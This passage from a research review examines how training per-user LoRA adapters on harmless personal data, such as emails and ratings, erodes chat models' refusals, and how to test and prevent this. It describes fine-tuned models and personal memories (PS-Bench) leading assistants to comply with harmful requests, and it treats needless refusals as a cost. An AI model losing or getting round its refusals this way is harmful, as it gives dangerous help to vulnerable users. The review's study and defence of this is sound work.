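Across the individual runs, the Llama adapters ended between 34.0% and 59.0%, and the fully trained versions between 53.5% and 84.4%. Both methods used the same data and number of steps, but the learning rate was 0.0002 for the adapters and 0.00002 for full training. Using the same rate for both would not have made the comparison fair either, because a given rate has different effects in the two methods. A better test would train both until they fit the data equally well. The two judges also agreed less often on the fully trained models' replies (93.3%), because those replies were less fluent.

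Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the widest gap after 100 examples. They argue that LoRA limits how much a short run can disturb refusals, but that the disturbance accumulates over a long one. LoRA therefore looks like the safer choice for a small archive, though an adapter can still remove a large share of a model's refusals.

### Rank

Cao and colleagues used rank 16 for every adapter in their comparison, so their results can't show how rank affects refusals. No published experiment appears to have varied only rank, over a wide range, and measured a language model's refusals after harmless training. The closest is the follow-up test by Taraghi and colleagues, in which safety was no worse at rank 16 than at rank 4.

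Such an experiment would need some care, because most LoRA software multiplies the adapter's output by a scaling factor:

Wx + (α / r) BAx

Here r is the rank and α is a constant the trainer chooses. Cao and colleagues set α to 32, which gives a factor of 2 at rank 16. If they had raised the rank to 64 and kept α at 32, the factor would have dropped to 0.5. The larger adapter might then have looked safer only because its output was multiplied by a smaller factor.

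The other evidence on rank answers different questions:

- Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained adapters at ranks 16 and 64 but averaged their results over both.
- *SaLoRA* (2025) compared several ranks using a probe on Llama-2-chat-7B. The probe's accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer after LoRA training, but that isn't a refusal rate.
- In *SPQR* (2025), higher ranks cost more safety, but the models generated images.
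- *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found only a slight effect of rank on adapters trained to make a model safer. Very large ranks weakened the improvement.

Harmless training can weaken refusals within 25 steps at rank 16, so a small adapter may already have enough capacity to do this. A higher rank gives the adapter more capacity to change the model, but it may not weaken refusals further.

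### Reading the damage from an adapter's weights

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether an adapter's weights can be used to predict how much it weakens refusals, using 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If they can, a phone could check a new adapter without running hundreds of harmful requests.

Ten of the adapters came from ordinary supervised training on preferred answers. The other 14 came from preference training with the labels reversed, which taught the model to favour the worse answer. Eight of these reversed judgements about harmlessness and six about helpfulness. Paul then described each adapter by the size, shape and direction of the weight change BA in each layer, and trained a classifier to recognise the abnormal ones.

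The adapters with reversed harmlessness gave harmful answers to 26.6% of requests on average, compared with 15.3% for those with reversed helpfulness and 11.2% for the ordinary ones. Across the 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. For reversed harmlessness, compliance rose almost steadily from 50 to 1,000 training steps and then levelled off.

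This result is promising for detecting deliberately harmful training, but it is much weaker evidence about emails. The ten ordinary adapters differed only in their random seeds, so the experiment hardly tested whether the classifier can rank ordinary adapters by the damage they do. The classifier also failed badly on adapters that Paul had constructed without training, rating all of them healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences. To check per-user adapters this way, someone would first have to measure refusals in a set of them and train the classifier on the results.

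### Chance

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with quite different refusals, because the seed affects details such as the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the median gap between seeds was 5 points overall, about 7 points after instruction-style training and only 1 point after task-style training. The seed therefore mattered more with instruction-style data, which is also the kind that weakened refusals.

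Among the adapters, Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca varied most, with its three runs ending at 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%. Results could vary even more when all the weights were updated. Runs of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way on Dolly ended between 53.5% and 84.4%.

A spread of 7 points among three runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4. If a researcher compares two settings, such as rank 8 and rank 16, with k runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

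4 × √(2 / k)

If refusal rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two ranks has a standard error of 5.7 points with one run at each rank, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The standard error falls to 3.3 points with three runs at each rank and 2 points with eight. Detecting a 5-point effect of rank would take about eight runs at each setting, but many published comparisons use one to three.

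The test itself also adds random variation to the results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite evidence that temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words, substantially affects safety measurements. Cao and colleagues avoided this randomness by always taking the most probable word.

The average loss over seeds is only a rough guide for someone with a single adapter, because their training run may have weakened refusals more than average.

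### How a phone's training budget compares

The adapters in the iPhone study were trained for more steps than those of Cao and colleagues, but each step was much smaller. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training can move the weights. The measure makes some sense because both studies used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its updates so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate per step.

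The learning rate times the number of steps is the distance a weight would move if every step pointed the same way. If the steps pointed in random directions, the typical distance would be the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. In real training, the distance falls between the two.

| Run | Steps | Learning rate | All steps in one direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
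| Cao and colleagues, first 25 steps | 25 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0010 |
| Cao and colleagues, whole run | 200 | 0.0002 | 0.040 | 0.0028 |
| iPhone, 405 reviews | 1,215 | 0.00001 | 0.012 | 0.0003 |
| iPhone, 987 reviews, if completed | 2,961 | 0.00001 | 0.030 | 0.0005 |

By the simple product, the 405-review run on the phone has about 30% of the budget of a full run by Cao and colleagues. But their learning rate declines during training, which roughly halves their budget, to 0.02. If the learning rate on the phone stayed constant, the 405-review run would have about 60% of their budget, and the 987-review run would exceed it.

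The comparison with the first 25 steps is more worrying, because those steps raised harmful compliance by a median of 9 points in the runs that ended with weakened refusals. The phone's 405-review run would move the weights further than those 25 steps if its own steps mostly agree in direction, and much less far if they don't. Training on one example at a time makes the direction of each step noisier, so the smaller estimate is probably more accurate. Neither estimate accounts for the scaling factor α / r, the different base models or the phone's smaller adapters, which had half the rank and covered two matrices per attention layer instead of four.

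Many phone adapters would need far less training than this. Geyko and colleagues also trained on film-tagging histories with a median of 36 records, which took about 3 minutes. Three passes over 36 records take 108 steps, and at the same learning rate, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate is only 0.001.

An email assistant could easily be trained for more steps. One of the *Panza* donors supplied 133 training emails. Three passes over them at the batch size Cao and colleagues used would take about 50 steps. At their learning rate, the median rise by then was 18 points in the runs that lost refusals. This comparison assumes that emails have the same effect as Alpaca examples, and that repeating 133 examples does as much harm as training on 400 different ones. Both assumptions could be wrong, but a short run on a small archive is clearly not safe just because it is short.

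### No scaling law for lost refusals

A scaling law is a formula that predicts some quantity from the size of a model, a dataset or a computing budget. No published law appears to predict how many refusals a model loses after fine-tuning on harmless data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists several laws for the success of attacks on models, but these relate success to the attacker's effort. In one, success roughly follows a power law in the number of attempts.

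A formula for predicting how much fine-tuning weakens refusals would need different constants for different models and kinds of data. After LoRA training on the same 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 44.8% of requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 9.1%. For maths data, the constant would be close to zero in most models but large in OLMo-2-13B. Until someone can explain these differences, a formula fitted to one model would be of little use for another.

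### What to expect from different personal data

Within the ranges researchers have tried, the type of data predicts the loss of refusals better than any training setting does. Newer results mostly agree with the division between instruction-style and task-style data. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA training raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31%, and that instruction-following and commonsense data did the most damage. The commonsense result fits the division less well, because commonsense questions usually have a known answer.

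Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that task-style training slightly changed how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers. Before training, 5.1% of its answers were harmful. In the most accurate version for each task, the rate was 6.9% after training on school maths, 3.6% after science problems, 6.5% after multiple-choice science questions and 7.8% after yes-or-no questions.

By analogy, the effect of a per-user adapter should depend on what its owner trains it to write. The predictions below apply to adapters with the same base model and training settings.

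| Personal data | Closest tested data | Expected loss of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant's saved replies | Instruction-style | Large, perhaps 15 to 22 points |
| Emails written from instructions | Mostly instruction-style, but with one kind of request | Noticeable, probably smaller |
| Headlines and titles | Between the two | Small |
| Ratings and tags | Task-style | A few points at most, in most models |

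The first row gives the median rises that Cao and colleagues measured on their instruction-style datasets. The other rows are rougher guesses. Emails could weaken refusals more than the table suggests, since fine-tuning on booking-support messages removed most strong refusals in Choudhari and Singh's experiment.

The main prediction is that training an adapter to draft emails will weaken refusals more than training one to predict ratings. Comparing existing adapters would not be a fair test, because the rating adapters on the phone were also trained with a very low learning rate. A fair test would use the same base model, number of steps and learning rate for both kinds of adapter. If the rating adapters then weakened refusals as much as the email adapters, the analogy with public datasets would be wrong.

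The harmfulness of adapters trained on ratings is also hard to measure. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge labelled many of these answers unsafe. After such training, the measured rate of harmful answers in Qwen3-4B rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. An adapter trained on ratings might similarly reply "4" to a request for help with a burglary. That reply neither refuses nor helps, and a test that counts it as harmful would make the adapter look much more dangerous than it is.

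## What studies of per-user adapters measure and how refusals could be tested

Researchers have trained per-user adapters since at least 2024, and a study of that kind could test these predictions directly by adding one measurement. The main papers instead measure how well a model matches its user. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Its method, LINEUP, learns a bank of small weight changes from many people and mixes them for each new person, so it trains only eight numbers per user, compared with 4.19 million for an OPPU adapter. LINEUP scored best on all 12 measures across six tasks, and all 12 assess how well a model predicts or imitates the user.

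| Study | Starting model | People and records | Measures | Test of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPU, Tan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 100 people per task; papers, news, films, reviews, tweets | Accuracy, rating error, word overlap | None |
| Panza, Nicolicioiu and colleagues | Three chat models | Nine email archives, plus volunteers' own email | Word overlap, style, general knowledge, human ratings | Not among its measures |
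| P2P | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Histories of tags, ratings, titles and longer texts | Accuracy, rating error, word overlap | Not in the main experiments |
| iPhone study | SmolLM3-3B | Product reviews and film tags | Accuracy, similarity to the user's text, time, battery use | None |
| LINEUP, Sui and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | About 100 people for most tasks; films, news, reviews, papers, tweets | Accuracy, rating error, word overlap, storage | Not in the main experiments |
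| WASP, Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32 to 200 people per test set; similar records plus longer texts | Accuracy, rating error, word overlap, computing cost, storage | None |

Word overlap here means scores such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count the word sequences that a generated text shares with what the person wrote. These scores can't be used on a reply to a request for help with a burglary, because the person's archive contains no correct reply to compare it with.

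Nicolicioiu and colleagues looked for side effects, but none of the six benchmarks behind their figure of over 98% for general knowledge measures refusals. TruthfulQA, the one that could be mistaken for a safety test, measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The figure comes from models trained on the emails of one donor, David. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 66.9 across the six benchmarks, the LoRA version 66.7, and a version that combined LoRA with a sparse set of extra weights 65.8.

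The team also chose its training settings without regard to refusals. It tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001 and one to nine passes over the data, then picked the values that gave the best word overlap on two donors' archives. A lower learning rate or fewer passes might have kept more refusals while matching the donors' style slightly less well, but this procedure could not have shown that.

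Tan and colleagues warn that biased records could produce prejudiced answers, and they call for monitoring to keep personalised models fair and harmless. Nicolicioiu and colleagues worry about impersonation and cheating at school, and Sui and colleagues worry about privacy, bias and computing costs. None of the three discussions of risk mentions that the model could lose its existing safety training.

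### Starting models with no refusals to lose

OPPU and LINEUP both start from Llama-2-7B, the base model without safety training, so adding a refusal test to either study as published would not show whether personal data weakens refusals.

Sui and colleagues chose Llama-2-7B to match the released code of most earlier methods, which lets them compare scores fairly. But a choice made in 2024 still shaped experiments in October 2026 as a result. The smallest useful change would be to repeat one task with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has the same size and architecture and refuses almost all plainly worded harmful requests.

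The other studies in the table start from chat models, so their methods could reveal a loss of refusals. But WASP and the iPhone study first train the model on many people's tasks and merge the result into its weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat model complies with 3% of harmful requests, the merged model with 11%, and the merged model plus one person's adapter with 12%. A researcher who used the merged model as the baseline would report a rise of 1 point, though the rise from the original chat model would be 9 points.

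Xie and colleagues have already built the two versions needed to separate the effects of the two stages. In one experiment, they skipped the shared task training and trained their adapter-writing network directly on the chat model. This version still beat the comparison methods on seven of eight average scores. Measuring refusals in both versions would show how much of any drop in refusals comes from the shared training.

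### One reward model per user

The nearest study to measure safety after training on individual users' data is about reward models, which score answers and which developers use to train chat models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, trained a separate reward model for each user with rank-16 LoRA adapters. Each training example has a request x, an answer y⁺ that the user preferred and an answer y⁻ that the user rejected. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the user's choice:

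P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If a reward model scores a refusal 2 points above a harmful answer, the refusal has a 0.88 probability of being preferred. If training on someone's harmless preferences lowers that difference by 3 points, to −1, the probability drops to 0.27. A chat model trained with these scores would learn to give the harmful answer.

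The researchers used three datasets. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite preferences for expertise, detail and style. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models supply the simulated users' preferences. TL;DR contains five real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers then ran RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The table shows the RewardBench safety scores as percentages.

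| Reward model | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on users' preferences | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| One model per user | 82 | 88 | 93 |
| One model for all users | 70 | 83 | 87 |

Dong and colleagues report up to 20% safety misalignment from personalisation, which overstates the effect of training on one user's data. The models trained for one user lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. They lost 20 points only in ordinary chat, on P-SOUPS. The models trained on everyone's preferences did worse on safety than the single-user models on all three datasets.

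The pooled P-SOUPS model probably did badly because its users contradict each other by design. It predicted their preferences correctly only 49% of the time, no better than guessing, so it became less safe without learning what they prefer. Contradictory training data may therefore explain more of the loss in safety than personalisation does.

Individual training did no harm on TL;DR, the only dataset from real people. That is mildly reassuring, but five annotators choosing between summaries are a narrow sample of human preferences. The losses on the other two datasets come from simulated users, whose choices are more consistent than a person's. The study also did not train chat models with these reward models, so it does not show how many refusals a user would lose.

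### Harmless memories in the prompt

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (January 2026) introduced PS-Bench, a benchmark that directly tests chat assistants' answers. It contains 750 harmful requests in eight categories and the conversation histories of ten fictional people. The researchers combined five models with five memory systems and added three retrieved memories to each prompt. The comparison version without memories kept the same instruction to act as a personal assistant, so that instruction cannot explain the difference in results.

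The paper reports that memories raised attack success by 15.8% to 243.7% in relative terms. The table shows the two extremes and two results in between.

| Model and memory system | Without memories | With memories | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 | 23.1% | 26.8% | 3.7 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Mem0 | 8.6% | 14.0% | 5.3 | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o, MemU | 14.5% | 29.3% | 14.8 | 102.3% |
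| DeepSeek-V3.2, LDAgent | 9.0% | 30.9% | 21.9 | 243.7% |

The rise in percentage points is easier to interpret than the relative rise, which a low starting rate inflates. A rise of 22 points is still as large as the median rise Cao and colleagues found after fine-tuning on Alpaca, even though the weights did not change here.

The researchers call the cause intent legitimation, in which harmless facts about a person make a harmful request look reasonable. In their example, an assistant that remembered a user's hiking trips treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires. To test this explanation, they added conversations about a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness. Compliance with harmful requests rose mainly in categories of harm that matched the theme, and otherwise stayed level or fell. This makes it unlikely that longer prompts alone caused the rise, though the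 main experiment had no control with three irrelevant passages.

They also wrote 1,986 harmful requests to fit the lives of the ten people. Qwen3-235B-A22B complied with these about as often as with the ordinary requests when it had no memories, but far more often when it had them. The rise was largest for Deborah, who has lost people close to her and relies on the assistant for emotional support, and only slight for Evan, who mostly talks about daily routines.

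A partial remedy was to have the assistant look for memories that might make a request seem justified and add a reminder not to use them as justification. With the MemOS memory system, this cut GPT-4o-mini's rate from 28.7% to 19.6%, below its 23.1% without memories. With another system, A-Mem, the reminder also made the assistant noticeably worse at answering questions about past conversations.

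An adapter might produce a similar effect, since it also carries information about the person into every answer. But it stores that information in weights, and a model can identify and discount a memory in its prompt more easily than something it learned in training. PS-Bench can't show whether an adapter trained on Deborah's messages would make the model more willing to help Deborah in particular, but its requests would be a good way to test this.

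### Why the evaluations leave refusals out

The omission is understandable for narrow tasks. If an app only lets a model choose one of 15 film tags, nobody can send it a harmful request, so its refusals hardly matter. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task per user, but they also present OPPU as suitable for any kind of text generation. Refusals matter for that wider use, and they already matter for Panza, because its owner can type any instruction into a Gmail draft.

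Personal data is also scarce. Nicolicioiu and colleagues knew of only one public collection of personal email, the Enron archive, and Tan and colleagues left one task out of their benchmark because they could not access its private data. This shortage makes it hard to train realistic adapters, but existing ones can still be tested for refusals, because the test uses publicly available harmful requests and needs no further records from the user.

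If a company uses a separate filter to catch harmful requests or answers, testing the adapter alone would exaggerate the danger to its customers, so a fair test would run the service both with and without the filter. An assistant that runs on the owner's own computer or phone may have no filter, and then this concern doesn't apply. Panza and the iPhone study both run their models on the user's device, and Xie and colleagues offer WASP for the same purpose. A general filter would also struggle to tell whether an email to the tennis club should mention Tom's epilepsy.

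An accidental loss of refusals could matter a great deal to a person in a crisis, who may turn to whichever assistant they already use and never meant to change its safety. PS-Bench includes some requests about self-harm. A weakened email assistant probably gives little extra help to a determined criminal, who can already download a model without refusals.

The computation required is a weak reason not to test refusals in per-user adapters. Tan and colleagues trained 100 adapters one after another in between 12 minutes and 12 hours, depending on the task, on a server with three graphics processors. Sending each adapter 300 harmful requests would produce 30,000 replies. At 128 tokens each, that is 3.84 million tokens, which a similar server could easily generate.

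### What to compare

Testing a model before and after training shows whether its refusals have weakened, but not why. Fine-tuning on anyone's data might have had the same effect. To find out whether the person's own data made the difference, researchers could give the same requests to several versions of the model.

| Version | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|
| The chat model as released | The starting rate |
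| The model after shared task training, if there is any | The effect of other people's records |
| An adapter trained on neutral text | The effect of fine-tuning itself |
| An adapter trained on the person's records | The total effect |
| An adapter trained on someone else's records | Whether a match between the person and the request matters |

The neutral text could be encyclopedia passages by many writers, turned into instructions and answers by the method used for the emails. The two adapters should have the same rank, learning rate, number of steps and amount of target text. The effect of the personal text is then

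harmful compliance with the personal adapter − harmful compliance with the neutral adapter

Suppose the rates are 2% before training, 9% with the neutral adapter and 12% with the personal one. Fine-tuning in general would account for 7 points of the 10-point rise, and the person's emails for only 3. Without the neutral adapter as a control, a researcher would attribute all 10 points to the emails.

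The last row of the table is based on a test by Xie and colleagues of whether WASP learns about individuals. They gave the model the right person's history, another person's history or none, and found that the right history did at least as well as both alternatives 58% of the time across ten tasks. A refusal test could use PS-Bench's approach to write harmful requests that fit Ruth's life, then give them to the model with her adapter, with Marek's and with none. If the model complies only when it has Ruth's adapter, the personal match is the likely cause. If it also complies when it has Marek's, a general weakening is more likely.

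Adapters also need to be equally good at their job before their refusals can be compared, since an adapter that has learned almost nothing may keep every refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for judging safety together with the skill a model has gained, which would be simple to do with email assistants. Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured word overlap and style after training on 25, 50, 75, 100 and 150 emails. Measuring refusals at the same points would show whether a model learns its owner's style before it loses its refusals, in which case stopping training early would help preserve them.

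If an assistant keeps learning, researchers should repeat the refusal test after several updates to see whether small losses accumulate. WASP, for example, produces a new adapter with each batch of records.

### Which requests to include

A single list of plainly worded crimes would miss several ways in which a personal adapter could fail. A fuller test would include:

- **Plain harmful requests** from public collections, to allow comparison with other studies.
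- **Harmful requests in the training format**, such as an instruction to write an email that tricks a pensioner out of money.
- **Harmful requests that fit the person's life**, because PS-Bench found that these exploit personal information best.
- **Privacy requests** about people in the records, from askers who should and should not get an answer.
- **Harmless requests that look harmful**, such as how to kill a computer process, to detect needless refusals.
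- **Ordinary tasks**, to check that the adapter does what its owner wants.

The right answer to a request for personal information depends on who is asking. PS-Bench plants invented personal details in a user's history and treats later disclosure as a failure. In one of its examples, a user filling in a change-of-address form asks the assistant for their own current address, which many people would want it to provide. A test for Ruth's adapter should therefore state whether the question comes from Ruth, her sister or a stranger, and include cases where answering is correct.

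Needless refusals matter because a model can pass the harm test by refusing too much. If an adapter lowered harmful compliance from 4% to 2% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 30%, its owner would probably stop using it.

Panza allows a further check that needs no harmful prompts. Giving its assistant a few dozen meaningless instructions after training would show whether it still follows its rule for declining nonsense.

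### Errors in scoring

Automatic judges' mistakes matter most when harmful answers are rare. In PS-Bench, the judge's labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3% of 160 answers, or all but about six. That is good enough to detect a 20-point rise in the rate of harmful answers, but less reliable for a 2-point rise.

Let s be the share of harmful answers that a judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the true rate of harmful answers is t, the measured rate is

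m = s t + f (1 − t)

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.03, a true rate of 2% appears as 4.8%. Now suppose that fine-tuning makes the replies terse and odd, so that the judge wrongly flags 6% of safe answers instead of 3%. The measured rate becomes 7.8%, though the model is no more harmful than before. Researchers can correct for this with

t = (m − f) / (s − f)

but only if they estimate s and f separately for each kind of model. They should therefore ask people to check a sample of answers from the personal adapters, and not assume that a judge tested on ordinary chatbots works equally well on someone's email style.

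Results also depend on whether the judge scores harmful content or compliance, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the two can move in opposite directions during training. Reporting both, along with the share of incoherent replies, is safest.

Randomness in the model's own answers is another source of inconsistent scores. Always choosing the most probable word makes a test repeatable, but it hides answers that a user would get only sometimes. If a model gives a harmful answer in 20% of attempts, its most probable answer may well be a refusal. A user who tries five times would still get at least one harmful answer with a probability of

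1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A good test would record the repeatable answer and several random ones, at the settings the real assistant uses.

### How many requests

Suppose a test has n harmful requests, and the model complies with a share p₁ before training and p₂ after it. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 300 requests, a rise from 2% to 12% means 36 compliant answers instead of 6. The standard error of the difference is about 2.0 points, so the rise is about five standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. A rise from 2% to 4% means 12 compliant answers instead of 6. The standard error is then 1.4 points, so the rise is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

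Detecting the smaller rise requires more requests. With 580 requests, the rise would equal two standard errors, but a researcher would need about 1,140 for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

Using the same requests before and after training can make the test more sensitive. Let b be the number of requests that the model newly complies with and c the number that it newly refuses. The size of the change in standard errors is then roughly

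(b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose compliance rises from 6 requests to 12. If the model still complies with the original six and adds six more, b is 6 and c is 0, so the increase is 2.4 standard errors. If it complies with ten new requests but refuses four of the original six, the increase is only 1.6 standard errors. The overall rates are the same in both cases, so researchers should publish the result for each request.

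These calculations leave out variation between random seeds, so each person's adapter also needs to be trained several times. LINEUP already averages its task scores over three runs, and the same runs could supply refusal scores.

### How many people

An average over a small group can look safe even if a few people's adapters fail badly. If 1% of all users' adapters fail badly, the probability that a random sample of k users includes none of these failures is 0.99ᵏ, or about 0.6 for 50 users. The table applies the same calculation to the sizes of existing studies.

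| People in the sample | Chance of missing a failure that affects 1% | Chance of missing one that affects 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5, as in the main iPhone measurements | 95% | 77% |
| 9, as in Panza's email datasets | 91% | 63% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 100, as in each OPPU task | 37% | 0.6% |
| 200, as in WASP's larger test sets | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 300 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

So a test would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the rare failures. By the same formula, if none of 50 adapters fails, the true share of failures could still plausibly be as high as 6%.

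The calculation assumes a random sample, which existing studies don't always use. Tan and colleagues tested the 100 people with the longest histories for each task. Xie and colleagues tested a random sample and a second group whose profiles differed most from those in the training data. Testing unusual people is a sensible way to look for unusual failures, but researchers should report those results separately, because they would distort an estimate for typical users.

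Different users' adapters may change a model's weights in similar ways. Sui and colleagues trained OPPU adapters separately and compared them. In one group of users' adapters, they found 32 directions of change that captured 54% to 68% of the weight changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size. Random directions captured less than 1%. If the shared changes are responsible for weaker refusals, most users' models would weaken by a similar amount, and even a small study would detect it. The remaining changes could still cause rare failures, and a small weight change can have a large effect.

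To test adapters from 300 people, researchers could start with 50 harmful requests per adapter and retest any adapter that complies with eight or more. An adapter with a true compliance rate of 2% would almost never reach eight, while one with a rate of 40% almost always would. This first round takes 15,000 answers, compared with 90,000 if every adapter received 300 requests. It would miss an adapter that fails only in one narrow area, such as medical advice, so the 50 requests should cover many kinds of harm.

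### Testing adapters without reading anyone's email

A study of real archives also has to protect the people in them. Nicolicioiu and colleagues did this by having six volunteers train assistants on their own exported email. The volunteers ran a supplied script that gave each model 16 fixed instructions, then rated the answers themselves, so the researchers did not need to see the archives. This took each volunteer one to two hours, not counting the wait for exports and training.

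A refusal test could follow the same procedure with a different list of requests. The script would give the model the harmful, private and harmless requests before and after training, score the replies on the volunteer's computer, and send back only the label for each request. The replies should stay on that computer because the model might leak private facts in them. To check the judge's labels, volunteers could read a small sample of their own model's replies and mark any labels that are wrong. They would be warned about the content and could skip it.

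The volunteers in the *Panza* study all had technical degrees because they had to train the models without help. A study of 300 people would need software that trains the models automatically, or it would test adapters for a very unrepresentative group of email writers.

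## Ways to keep refusals while training on personal data

A method for preserving refusals in a personal email assistant has to work with a few hundred examples, keep private records away from the provider, keep working when the owner retrains the assistant, and preserve the owner's writing style. Nobody appears to have tested such a method on one person's archive. Most experiments used standard datasets such as Alpaca or school maths, and some deliberately mixed in harmful examples.

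### Adding refusals to the training data

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. This leaves the person's records as they are, unlike removing identifiers, dropping the examples that most harm privacy, or rewriting conversations to make the users more disagreeable. Qi and colleagues tried this remedy on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests whose answers got the worst possible harm score.

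| Training data | No refusals added | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 obedience examples | 87.3 | 43.3 with 3, 40.0 with 5, 13.0 with 10 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 91.8 | 72.1 with 10, 26.4 with 50, 23.0 with 100 |
| Alpaca | 31.8 | 21.8 with 250, 19.7 with 500, 22.1 with 1,000 |

Ten refusals are half of the data when mixed with ten obedience examples, but 1,000 refusals are only about 2% of the Alpaca mixture. The smaller share may partly explain the weaker result, though going from 500 refusals to 1,000 did not help. The model never returned to its original rate, which was 5.5% in the Alpaca test. Qi and colleagues expected this because the original safety training used reinforcement learning, while the refusals were added only through supervised training.

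*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on data with about 5% refusals often responded safely to about 95% of harmful requests. For the *Panza* donor with 133 training emails, 5% would be seven refusals. Seven examples can't cover many kinds of harm, so a small archive probably needs a larger share of refusals.

The provider can write the refusals in advance and include them in the training software, so it doesn't need to see any emails. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a code model, in which the provider keeps its own harmful test requests and one standard refusal, both independent of the customer's data. Screening the customer's data instead would mean reading it, and would miss a lot of harmful content. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful requests through three moderation tools, the best one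 flagged 17, and such tools would find nothing to flag in a harmless archive.

For an email assistant, some of the added requests should probably be for harmful emails. If every request for an email in the data is followed by an email and only plain questions are followed by refusals, the model could learn to refuse based on a request's format instead of whether it is harmful.

### The cost in needless refusals

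Adding refusals to the training data can make a model turn down harmless requests. *DataRx* varied the share of safety examples mixed into school maths data and found that safer models generally refused more harmless requests. The choice of examples mattered as well as their number, and models trained with a few well-chosen ones complied with considerably fewer harmful requests.

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, and including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can reduce this. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on difficult harmful requests refused 32% to 36% of plain harmless requests. Adding an equal number of harmless look-alikes cut this to between 14% and 17%, but the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another.

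Ordinary harmless data is a poor substitute for harmless requests that share wording with the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 such requests that they wrote themselves. In one experiment, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 67% with Alpaca, and the 248 matched examples gave a better balance overall. The wording of Ruth's emails to the plumber is closer to Alpaca's, so someone adding refusals to them should also add harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process.

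The wording of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits each refusal into a stock statement and an explanation. The stock statements led models to rely on superficial cues, while training on the explanations alone reduced needless refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. This approach could also suit an email assistant, whose owner doesn't want stock apologies in their drafts.

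### Blocking changes along safety directions

SaLoRA, published in January 2025, restricts what an adapter can add to the model's internal states. Before training, it runs about 300 harmful requests and their safe replies through the model and finds the 32 strongest directions in each adapted layer's output. If the columns of U hold those directions, the method places a fixed filter after the adapter:

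C = I − UUᵀ

The layer then computes

W′x + CBAx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Subtracting UUᵀ removes everything along the protected directions. Suppose an adapter wants to add (3, 4) to a two-number state and the first number is the protected direction. After the filter, it adds (0, 4). Training can change A and B, but not C.

The filter makes training harder, so SaLoRA also chooses new starting weights. Ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero. SaLoRA takes the r largest components of the original weight matrix, written as P, S and Q, and sets

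B₀ = TTᵀP√S and A₀ = √S Qᵀ

where T holds the layer's strongest output directions on a small sample of the user's own data. The adapter therefore begins with directions that the task already uses. To keep the model's behaviour unchanged at the start, the method subtracts the adapter's initial contribution:

W′ = W − CB₀A₀

Without these starting weights, models trained with the filter did worse on commonsense questions than models with ordinary LoRA.

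*SaLoRA* tested the method after one training pass over Alpaca, with no harmful examples. The table shows results for rank-16 adapters, as the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 |
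| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8 | 82.5 | 31.7 |

These are good results on the kind of data most likely to weaken refusals. They may make the method look slightly better than it is, because the test requests came from the same public collection as the requests used to build the filter.

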